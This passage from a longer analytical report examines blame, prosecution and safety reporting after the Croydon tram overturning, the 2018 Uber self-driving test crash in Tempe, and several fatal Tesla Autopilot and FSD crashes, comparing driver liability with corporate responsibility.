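Shortly before the Croydon accident, tram 2551 reached 80 km/h, the highest speed allowed, as it entered a run of three tunnels about 500 metres long. The driver, Alfred Dorris, should have slowed sharply after the tunnels because the curve beyond had a limit of 20 km/h, but he reached it at 73 km/h. The only speed limit sign was at the start of the curve, where it was far too late to brake.

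Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) that Dorris had probably lost awareness for a time on a stretch where he had little to do, possibly because he fell into a microsleep, a few seconds of sleep brought on by fatigue. The investigators found no evidence that his shift pattern had caused any tiredness. They also thought he might have become confused about his location and direction as he regained awareness.

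The tram had no system to monitor the driver's alertness or brake automatically for a curve. The branch's first recommendation was for technology that intervenes when a tram approaches a hazard too fast or its driver loses awareness. Like Garzón, Dorris was the only safeguard at a point where a brief lapse in attention could be fatal.

Another tram had taken the same curve too fast on 31 October, nine days earlier. A passenger complained, but the complaint had not led to any change at the curve before tram 2551 reached it. RAIB also found that some drivers were reluctant to report their own mistakes because of how they expected managers to react. It recommended that the industry build a culture in which staff feel able to report them.

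Those drivers were worried about their employer, so a law restraining prosecutors would not have reassured them. A driver who braked late and got round the curve safely had broken a rule, but nobody else might notice, and he could lose his job if he reported it. The nurses interviewed after RaDonda Vaught's conviction had similar worries about managers. The Dutch controllers, whose reports fell after the Schiphol trial, are a better example of fear of prosecutors.

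Employers can also check for speeding without waiting for drivers to report it. The trams carried data recorders, and regularly checking them for late braking would have raised q, the chance that somebody discovers an unreported error. Drivers might then have had more reason to report their errors, provided that managers who found late braking asked about the signs before considering discipline.

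### Keeping evidence from the police

Transport for London (TfL), the public body responsible for the tram network, described four simultaneous inquiries into the Croydon accident in *Tram overturning at Sandilands investigations update* (2018), a paper for one of its panels. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch was conducting the safety investigation, and the British Transport Police were investigating possible crimes. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), was checking for breaches of health and safety law, and TfL had commissioned its own study of root causes.

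Under regulations from 2005, the branch may not pass witness statements to the police unless the High Court orders it, but it does share technical evidence such as speed data and video. Dorris could therefore talk to the branch's inspectors without giving the prosecution a statement. As in the Zurich case, prosecutors could still read the published report, which mentioned the possible microsleep.

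The safety investigators also did not get everything they needed from the organisations. TfL audited the tram operator's management of staff fatigue in June 2017, but RAIB received the audit only after publishing its report that December, and had to reissue the report with an addendum (RAIB, 2018). TfL was itself under investigation at the time. The delay may have been an oversight, but rules that protect a driver's statement do not make a company hand over its documents.

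Garzón's own account went to the criminal court. The investigating judge knew partly from this statement where Garzón normally began to brake, which helped to prove that he had failed to do so. The statement also helped him, because the judge accepted his explanation that a driver has to answer the guard, who might be reporting a fire, and blamed him only for letting the conversation run on. A lawyer advising a driver after a future derailment would have to weigh both effects.

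Spain also has a separate safety investigation, but CIAF's *Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014) blamed only the driver. Antonio Benítez, a lawyer for the Santiago victims, complained in Ara's *The people investigating the Adamuz accident* (2026) that those investigating a fatal crash in January 2026 had spent 20 years at Renfe or held positions of authority. He represents people in dispute with the railway, but his concern is reasonable. A driver who trusts investigators to keep his statement from the police may still doubt that they will examine his employer closely.

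### The acquittal and the families

In 2019 British prosecutors decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone with manslaughter over the Croydon derailment. The ORR then charged Dorris with a lesser offence, failing to take reasonable care of his own safety and that of his 69 passengers. *Tram Driver cleared over Croydon crash* (Easton, 2023) reports that he denied having a microsleep and said he had become disorientated in the tunnel and thought he was heading the other way, which his defence blamed partly on poor lighting and signs. The jury unanimously acquitted him on 19 June 2023 after deliberating for less than two hours.

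TfL and the operating company, Tram Operations Limited, had already pleaded guilty to health and safety offences in June 2022 (Fraser, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Fraser*, 2023). Five weeks after the acquittal, the judge fined TfL £10 million and Tram Operations Limited £4 million (ORR, *TfL fined £10m and TOL fined £4m for Croydon tram crash failings*, 2023). The English result was nearly the reverse of the Spanish one, partly because the law differs. British prosecutors could charge the organisations with failing to keep passengers safe, and did not have to show that a particular manager would have prevented the deaths.

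After the acquittal, Danielle Wynne, whose grandfather Philip Logan died in the crash, said her family felt "truly let down by the justice system", London News Online's *Croydon tram crash driver cleared over derailment that killed seven people* reports. BBC's *Croydon tram crash* includes a blunter reaction: "But he did kill people. There has to be some kind of accountability."

There is a serious argument for prosecuting individuals. A safety report names nobody, and an organisation can plead guilty without any of its managers having to explain a decision in public. TfL gets much of its income from fares, so passengers helped to pay the fine. A trial puts a named person's conduct before a jury, and families can hear the evidence tested. At the 2021 inquest, which ended in a finding of accidental death, the coroner relied largely on the safety investigators and did not call the managers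 whom the families wanted to question. A no-blame investigation can, in this way, replace a hearing that might assign blame.

But the argument is at least as strong for prosecuting managers as for prosecuting drivers. After the order suspending Garzón's imprisonment, the Santiago victims' platform regretted that "nobody is responsible" after 13 years of struggle (Pérez Vilar, 2026, *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada*). Its president, Jesús Domínguez, had criticised the acquittal of the Adif official months before. Speaking for himself, he also said that the driver should not go to prison (Praza Pública, 2026, *Cando o Estado orixina as traxedias pon todos os aparatos de poder*). Protecting a driver who reports an error would not conflict with what he was asking for.

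## The Uber safety driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez's job was to watch a car drive itself and take over if it made a mistake, whereas Francisco José Garzón and Alfred Dorris were driving when they lost track of where they were. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the Uber test car she was supervising hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber.

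### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system it was still developing. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the road was dry and lit by street lights. Herzberg was crossing the road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

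| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle again, assumed stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Still a vehicle, now expected to continue along the next lane |
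| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, assumed stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
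| About 1 | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The hold ends; an alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed a little towards the end only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as an object that had just appeared, although she was walking across the road the whole time. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Yet operators told the investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to deal with them.

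Uber's engineers added the one-second hold because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the software gave the operator no warning. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

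The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate British test with a crash dummy, the factory system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

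An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead and in plain view. The NTSB calculated that Vasquez could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. This figure is cautious because it allows for the time needed to stop but not for the shorter distance a car covers while braking. A calculation based on distance gives her more than two and a half seconds to start braking.

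### What the board blamed

The board decided that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

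Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But the median also had brick paths that looked like a walkway, and the city replaced them with rocks after the crash. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test cars with an operator on board. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Uber had moved test cars there from California after refusing to get a testing permit.

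Uber had no safety division and no manager solely responsible for safety. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record problems on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both tasks to one person. Uber told the board that this let it run more cars. Some staff told Wired they had heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber denied that cost was a factor. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

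The change gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road and removed the colleague who might have noticed if she looked away too long. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber made these changes 20 months before prosecutors charged Vasquez.

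### Warnings and confessions inside Uber

Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to complain that some of the car operators seemed poorly trained and were damaging cars nearly every other day. He asked for a second operator in every car and a much smaller fleet. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators in Tempe, told Wired that his colleagues had been "very uneasy" about the move to one person. Five days is too short to say that Uber ignored Miller, but the trainers' concerns were older. As with the Renfe manager's warning about Angrois, the problem was how the company handled the information.

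Uber also asked operators to report themselves and their colleagues for breaking its ban on phones. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, photographed something at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers checked the video and showed him that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. They fired him, saying they had to set an example. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the office poster telling operators to leave their phones alone, also lost his job after a colleague saw him taking a photograph.

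Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine of them and fired the other nine. Managers seldom reviewed the videos unless someone had already reported a possible breach, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos.

In the model of the choice to report, these numbers weigh heavily against confessing. Suppose an operator who reports herself has the same 50% chance of dismissal as the 18 who were caught, so r is 50%. If managers would find only one unreported breach in 50, q is 2%, and s is again 50%. With L at 100, she should report only if the benefit to her is worth more than 49, compared with 2 at the model's starting point. The risk of dismissal was enough to produce this result long before prosecutors took an interest in test operators.

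The new camera largely solves this problem, because the company can see each lapse without operators having to admit it. Uber said it used the system for coaching. Whether operators would still talk openly about boredom or bad design presumably depends on whether Uber still uses it that way after someone has had several bad weeks.

### What Vasquez told police and investigators

Vasquez stopped the car and called emergency services. About two hours later, Officer Kyle Loehr read Vasquez her rights, including the warning that prosecutors could use her words in court. He said the case could in theory become criminal, but he did not expect it to. She kept talking and told him that the car had been working well and that she had seen Herzberg only "right at impact".

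Two nights later, officers came to collect her phones. She told them her lawyer did not want her to answer questions, but she did say at first that she had taken only her work phone in the car. She eventually handed over a personal phone as well.

In April she spoke to the safety investigators for three hours, with a lawyer Uber was paying for and Uber's own attorney present. She said her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to the dashboard tablet. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. In May the streaming service Hulu told police that her personal phone had been playing the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 pm until 9:59, a minute after the crash.

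Her defence lawyers later told prosecutors that she had only been listening to the show through the car's speakers, which Uber allowed (Kratter and Morrison, 2022, *Demand For Dismissal*). They said that her personal phone was on the passenger seat and that the phone by her knee was her work phone, which she was using to follow a constant stream of messages from headquarters, as Uber required. As evidence they pointed to the camera footage, where they said the work phone's black case was easy to tell from her personal phone's gold one.

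The streaming record would look the same whether she was watching or listening, so it cannot settle this. A detective told the grand jury that she had looked towards her right knee at least 166 times and had sometimes smiled or laughed, which could fit a television show or a joke from a colleague. But the lawyers' version contradicts what she had told the safety investigators about both phones. It also fits poorly with Uber's ban on phones and with the NTSB's list of operators' duties, which includes the tablet but no chat messages. Prosecutors did not rebut the claim. They said only that she could present it at trial, and the case never went to trial.

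If Uber did require operators to read messages while the car was moving, the safety investigators needed to know. Vasquez does not seem to have told them. She may not have thought of it, or it may not have been true, but with her employer's attorney in the room, she would also have had reason to leave it out.

Vasquez had only narrow legal protection for what she told the NTSB. US law bars the use of an NTSB report in civil suits for damages over the accident, but the rule does not mention criminal cases. Dorris's statement to the British rail investigators had stronger protection. The NTSB printed Vasquez's account of the phones alongside the data that contradicted it, so a prosecutor could read both. She had already given the police an account they could use, after Loehr's warning. She later stopped seeing her therapist because she feared prosecutors would demand evidence from the sessions.

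### Two possible defendants become one

The county attorney's office for Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 that county's attorney wrote in a one-page letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so she sent the case back to the original office to consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, because the video probably did not show the events accurately.

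She was probably right about the video. Tempe's police chief had seen it and said soon after the crash that any driver would have had trouble avoiding the collision because Herzberg came out of the shadows. But when officers tested the road at night in the same lighting, one of them could see a colleague standing in Herzberg's position from 637 feet away.

The safety board published its findings on Uber's safety culture in November 2019, eight months after Polk's letter. Prosecutors still did not charge the company. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she faced four to eight years in prison.

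Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they argued that prosecutors had withheld the evidence about the two phones, and that jurors never heard about an Uber employee who had warned the detective not to expect the company to be forthcoming. They also challenged how prosecutors had presented the standard of care. Negligent homicide required a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done in her situation, and the lawyers said prosecutors had wrongly let jurors compare her with someone driving an ordinary car instead of someone supervising an automated one.

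That comparison could help either side. People supervising automation usually pay less attention than people driving, so Vasquez's record of glances would look better compared with a typical supervisor's than with a typical driver's. But the legal standard is what a reasonable supervisor would do, which may be more than most supervisors manage. A supervisor who doesn't have to steer or brake might also be expected to watch the road more closely, since watching is most of the job.

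On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that the court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said, "The defendant had one job and one job only". The defence had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber left operators alone in the cars.

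### How far she was a moral crumple zone

Elish's definition requires that the person had limited control over what went wrong. Vasquez had little control in the last 1.2 seconds, when the software had registered an emergency but did not alert her for a second. But she had a duty to watch the road with or without an alert. Three weeks of training had taught her to keep her hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, and she had completed the same route 73 times.

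She also spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The show began streaming before the car left Uber's premises, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why she turned it on. Beltran, who had lost his own job over a photograph, told Wired that what she did was far worse.

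The case for Vasquez is that Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly. On her last trip, the car had prompted her to take over only once in 39 minutes. When Google used employees as backup drivers in 2013, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google abandoned the experiment within weeks. Under the substitution test, many of Vasquez's colleagues would probably have stopped paying attention too, especially when working alone and unsupervised.

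The board called her behaviour a "clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction" but also described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. Visual Expert, a website that analyses the crash, argues that the board's conclusion contradicts its own discussion of how badly people supervise automated cars. The two views are compatible, because complacency may explain why she felt safe looking at a phone without making it reasonable to look.

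On this evidence Vasquez was at fault for the crash, and the moral crumple zone poorly describes what she did in the car but fits what followed much better. She had no say in Uber's decisions to switch off the factory braking, delay its own braking and leave one person to supervise the system. She lost her job when Uber closed the Tempe operation, lived in motels to avoid reporters and waited more than two years to find out whether she would be charged. A month after Polk cleared the company, its self-driving unit received a $1 billion investment.

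### Why the charge reached only her

The evidence against Vasquez was a video of one person neglecting one task, and Arizona had a law against watching a video screen while driving. Uber's failings were spread across several decisions by different people, most of whom had an explanation. Uber switched off the factory braking because it interfered with the new radar, added the one-second hold to reduce false alarms, and stopped using a second person because the tablet made one seem unnecessary. No federal rule required emergency braking, so switching it off was legal.

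Causation is also harder to prove against a company. Volvo's simulations are much better evidence than anything the Spanish court had about what Andrés Cortabitarte's missing risk study would have changed. But the car still hit the pedestrian in 3 of the 20 simulations, which leaves room for reasonable doubt, although a pedestrian would be much more likely to survive those impacts, at under 10 mph. The health and safety charges in the Croydon case avoided this problem.

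*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two ways American law can attribute a crime to a company. It can hold the company responsible for what its employees do at work, or treat the intentions of its senior officers as the company's own. Neither fits the Tempe case very well, because using Vasquez's conduct against Uber would have meant proving her guilty too, and no senior officer intended anything like the crash.

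The paper argues that AI makes the problem worse because the law expects harm to come from either a tool that someone controls or a person who can be held liable. An autonomous system is neither, and its independence can hide the choices of the people who built and used it. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts use three features of the system as evidence about those people: the goals it pursues as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. Courts would then map how each person, company and AI system contributed to the harm and divide responsibility among them.

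In the Tempe case, the method would quickly lead to Uber's engineers and managers. The software could not predict a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and its safety features depended on an operator whom Uber rarely checked. But the safety board had already found this without a new legal theory, and prosecutors had its findings nine months before they charged Vasquez. Difficulty in tracing responsibility therefore does not explain why they charged only her. The framework seems more useful in civil cases, where a court can divide responsibility between several parties. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days and later with other relatives, so no court had the chance to do that for their claims.

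One argument for not prosecuting Uber is that its software was proprietary, so investigators needed the company to explain what the car had done. One investigator later praised its cooperation. A company expecting charges might have sent lawyers instead of engineers. The same reasoning would favour protecting Vasquez's account, since only she could say why she had looked down, but nobody offered her that protection.

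Uber's help also gave it influence over how others understood the crash. Three days after Herzberg's death, at a meeting Vasquez did not attend, Uber representatives told police and federal investigators that the software had detected Herzberg and that avoiding her had been Vasquez's job.

### Whether test operators reported less afterwards

Neither the safety investigation nor the press coverage measured any change in reporting by test operators. Uber's records would be of little help because the company grounded its cars the day after the crash and laid off its Tempe staff in May 2018. The indictment came more than two years later, so there were no reports from the same workforce to compare before and after it. The Dutch figures were possible because LVNL's controllers kept working and reporting throughout their colleagues' trial.

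The individual accounts show that operators had good reasons to keep quiet before anyone went to court. Uber's severance packages in Tempe may also have affected what people said afterwards, because they came with non-disclosure agreements that could discourage former operators from describing their working conditions. One employee, a technical programme manager, did telephone the detective on the case. He said he was worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame, and that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road. The 48-minute call seems to have had little effect on the case.

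## Drivers held liable after crashes involving Tesla driver assistance

Most people who supervise a car's automation do it in their own cars, without the wages or the three weeks of training that Rafaela Vasquez had. Tesla sells these drivers two driver assistance systems. Tesla says Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name after regulators and car experts complained that the old name was misleading, according to Fortune (2026).

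### A red light in Gardena

Kevin Aziz Riad had Autopilot on when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, on 29 December 2019, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad drove for a limousine service, but he was probably not working at the time, since Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* reports that his passenger was his girlfriend.

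Los Angeles prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) wrote that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partially automated car. Prosecutors had indicted Vasquez a year earlier, but she was supervising a test system meant to do all the driving. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. Autopilot only kept the car in its lane, so Riad was responsible for stopping at the light.

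He first pleaded not guilty, but in 2023 he changed his plea to no contest on both counts, including gross negligence, which let him accept the conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. The judge gave him two years of probation, on conditions including 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. Fortune (2023) reported that he also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

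Alcazar Lopez's widow blamed both Riad and Tesla, and thought probation was too lenient. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) quotes her asking how there could be justice while Riad was free. In the same article, experts interpret the charges as a warning to other drivers not to rely on Autopilot.

Because of the plea, no jury heard evidence on whether Autopilot had made Riad's inattention more likely. Six months after the sentence, following a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system meant to ensure that drivers were watching the road. Riad's lawyers might have used the recall to argue that Tesla shared the blame, though a weak attention check would not excuse running a red light.

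### A pressed accelerator in Katy

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy, a suburb of Houston, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver, Michael Butler, was delivering food for DoorDash. He told police that FSD had been driving, that he had changed the music on the touch screen and that he eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The last thing he remembered was being on Highway 6.

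Butler let investigators download the car's data, and Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* summarises what they allege it shows. FSD had driven him between deliveries for hours without incident. Near Avila's street it signalled and began to steer left, but then the accelerator went down and the wheel turned right. Within six seconds the pedal was fully pressed. The car reached 73 mph, hit the kerb of Avila's driveway and flew into the house. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) adds that investigators found no braking or mechanical fault and accuse Butler of rolling through a stop sign.

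Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July. The offence carries two to 20 years in prison, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*. Two weeks later, the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), stated that he had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100% on a road with a 30 mph speed limit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In mid-July Butler was still in jail on a $150,000 bond, with his next hearing due on 10 August, and no court had ruled on the allegations, according to Covering Katy News.

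If the logs are accurate, they refute his claim that the car was driving itself when it crashed, but they are weaker evidence that he was awake. Whether he was awake matters because Texas manslaughter requires recklessness, and an unconscious driver cannot knowingly disregard a risk. Prosecutors told the judge who set his bond that he was "completely sober, awake, and alert". Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system. These results make a blackout less likely but do not rule out a simple faint.

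Butler could also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, although he has not claimed this. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the pedal was still down after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). Elluswamy offered this as evidence against Butler, but a driver who had fainted or pressed the wrong pedal might also have kept his foot down.

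Investigators also found Google searches on Butler's phone from May, including "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches support the idea that he pressed the accelerator because he found the car too slow, but they do not explain why anyone would keep it pressed while heading towards a house.

Saying that a driver "overrode" the system can also suggest that all automation had stopped. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) notes that in an earlier Tesla with Autopilot, pressing the accelerator overrode only the speed control. The car kept steering and could still warn of a collision or brake in an emergency. FSD may work differently. If it works the same way, Avila's family could ask why the car didn't intervene during those six seconds, and the answer would matter in their lawsuit against Tesla even if Butler was fully awake.

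### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove the earlier Tesla through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told police at the scene, "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down", as quoted in WYSU's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

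McGee paid a $1,000 fine and settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. Angulo and Benavides's estate then went to trial against Tesla alone. According to a Fortune (2025) report from the start of the trial, their lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the major roads it was designed for, and that the system had detected the Tahoe without warning McGee. Tesla blamed McGee. Blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, but Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first case with a third-party victim. Judge Beth Bloom let the main design claims go to a jury.

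On 1 August 2025 the jurors put the victims' losses at $129 million (Reuters, 2025). They divided the fault between McGee and Tesla and added punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim.

| | George McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the $129 million | About $86.4 million, which he does not have to pay | About $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |

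Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. It also disputes how much it owes under a pretrial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* explains that Tesla calculates the cap from its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the award to about $172 million, while the plaintiffs calculate it from the full $129 million, which would leave the award intact.

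Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or else reduce the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. This is a serious objection to the argument about restricting Autopilot to certain roads, because a jury may be imposing a design rule that no regulator has adopted. But if the standard were whatever carmakers already do, they could avoid liability by all leaving out the same safeguard.

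The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award makes no sense because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can be reckless even if a careless driver caused more of the harm. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant.

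### Evidence held by a defendant

Tesla cars record far more than a driver could remember, but outsiders have often needed the company's help to read the data. Fortune (2018) reported that after a fatal crash in California in 2018, federal investigators needed records stored in a proprietary format that only Tesla could access. Investigators can read an airliner's recorders without the manufacturer's help.

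In the Benavides case, the missing item was a "collision snapshot", a package of data that the car sends to Tesla's servers after a serious impact. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. The technician later swore that he had never switched the computer on. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data.

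Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), that a hacker hired by the plaintiffs found the data on a chip from the car. It was marked for deletion, and he also found confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then said in court that it did have the data, and its lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy".

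An expert for the plaintiffs told jurors that Tesla had deleted the data from the car (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). A Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data was deleted or moved (Bolado, 2025, *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*). Whether this was concealment or incompetence, the police and the victims went for years without the best evidence of how the car had behaved, while McGee's admission was available from the first night.

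Tesla was much quicker in Katy, announcing four days after the crash that Butler had floored the accelerator. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that Butler's account "makes no sense". Avila's family is suing both Tesla and Butler, so the evidence the company published helped its own defence. The NTSB later reached the same conclusion about the pedal, which suggests that Tesla's statement was accurate. The family's lawyers still want to analyse the collision snapshot themselves, which is a sensible precaution after Benavides.

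Logs can also clear a driver. If Butler's logs had shown that nobody touched the accelerator, both the prosecutors' case and Tesla's defense would have been much weaker. A company should therefore not be able to choose which logs investigators see. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) describes lawyers discussing how to preserve a car's data whenever a driver blames the automation, but a driver without a lawyer may not know that the data exist.

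### Percentages and verdicts

The Benavides jurors could find McGee mostly at fault and still hold Tesla liable, because a civil court can divide responsibility in any proportion. A civil claim needs only to be more likely true than not. The division of fault also determines how much each side pays. With losses of $129 million, each percentage point of fault that Tesla could shift to McGee would save it $1.29 million, so his frank statements to the police were valuable to Tesla.

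A criminal jury decides whether each defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and it cannot reduce a driver's guilt by a percentage to account for the carmaker's share of the blame. Evidence about the car may persuade jurors that the driver was not grossly negligent, or persuade a judge to pass a lighter sentence. Otherwise the outcome does not reflect the company's part in the crash. Jurors can convict several defendants over one death, but only if prosecutors charge them all, and in Riad's case they charged only the driver.

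The two kinds of case can also affect each other. If a Texas jury convicts Butler, Tesla can point to the conviction when a civil jury divides the fault. If the civil jury put 90% of the fault on him, Tesla might owe only 10% of the family's losses. That would be fair if Butler knowingly floored the pedal, but Tesla has a financial interest in the prosecution and supplies some of its evidence.

Marquette's article on the Katy crash supports the use of criminal law, partly because McGee got little more than a "slap on the wrist" for killing a young woman. A civil trial cannot remedy that light punishment when the driver has already settled. However, Benavides, which involved no prosecutor, revealed more about how Tesla designed Autopilot than Riad's plea did.

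### Drivers without an employer

Private drivers have much the same duty to watch the road as Vasquez had. However, Uber trained its operators, while Tesla puts warnings in the owner's manual, so a court may reasonably expect less skill from a private driver. Drivers still don't need training to know that they shouldn't look at a phone while driving.

Butler's case complicates the comparison because DoorDash was paying him to deliver food, and he used FSD on the way. He had a commercial reason to hurry, as the captain at Haneda had a reason to get his crew home, but he apparently had no supervisor watching how he used the automation. An employer can take a distracted operator off the road after a week of lapses, but with a private driver that is left to the car's attention checks or the police.

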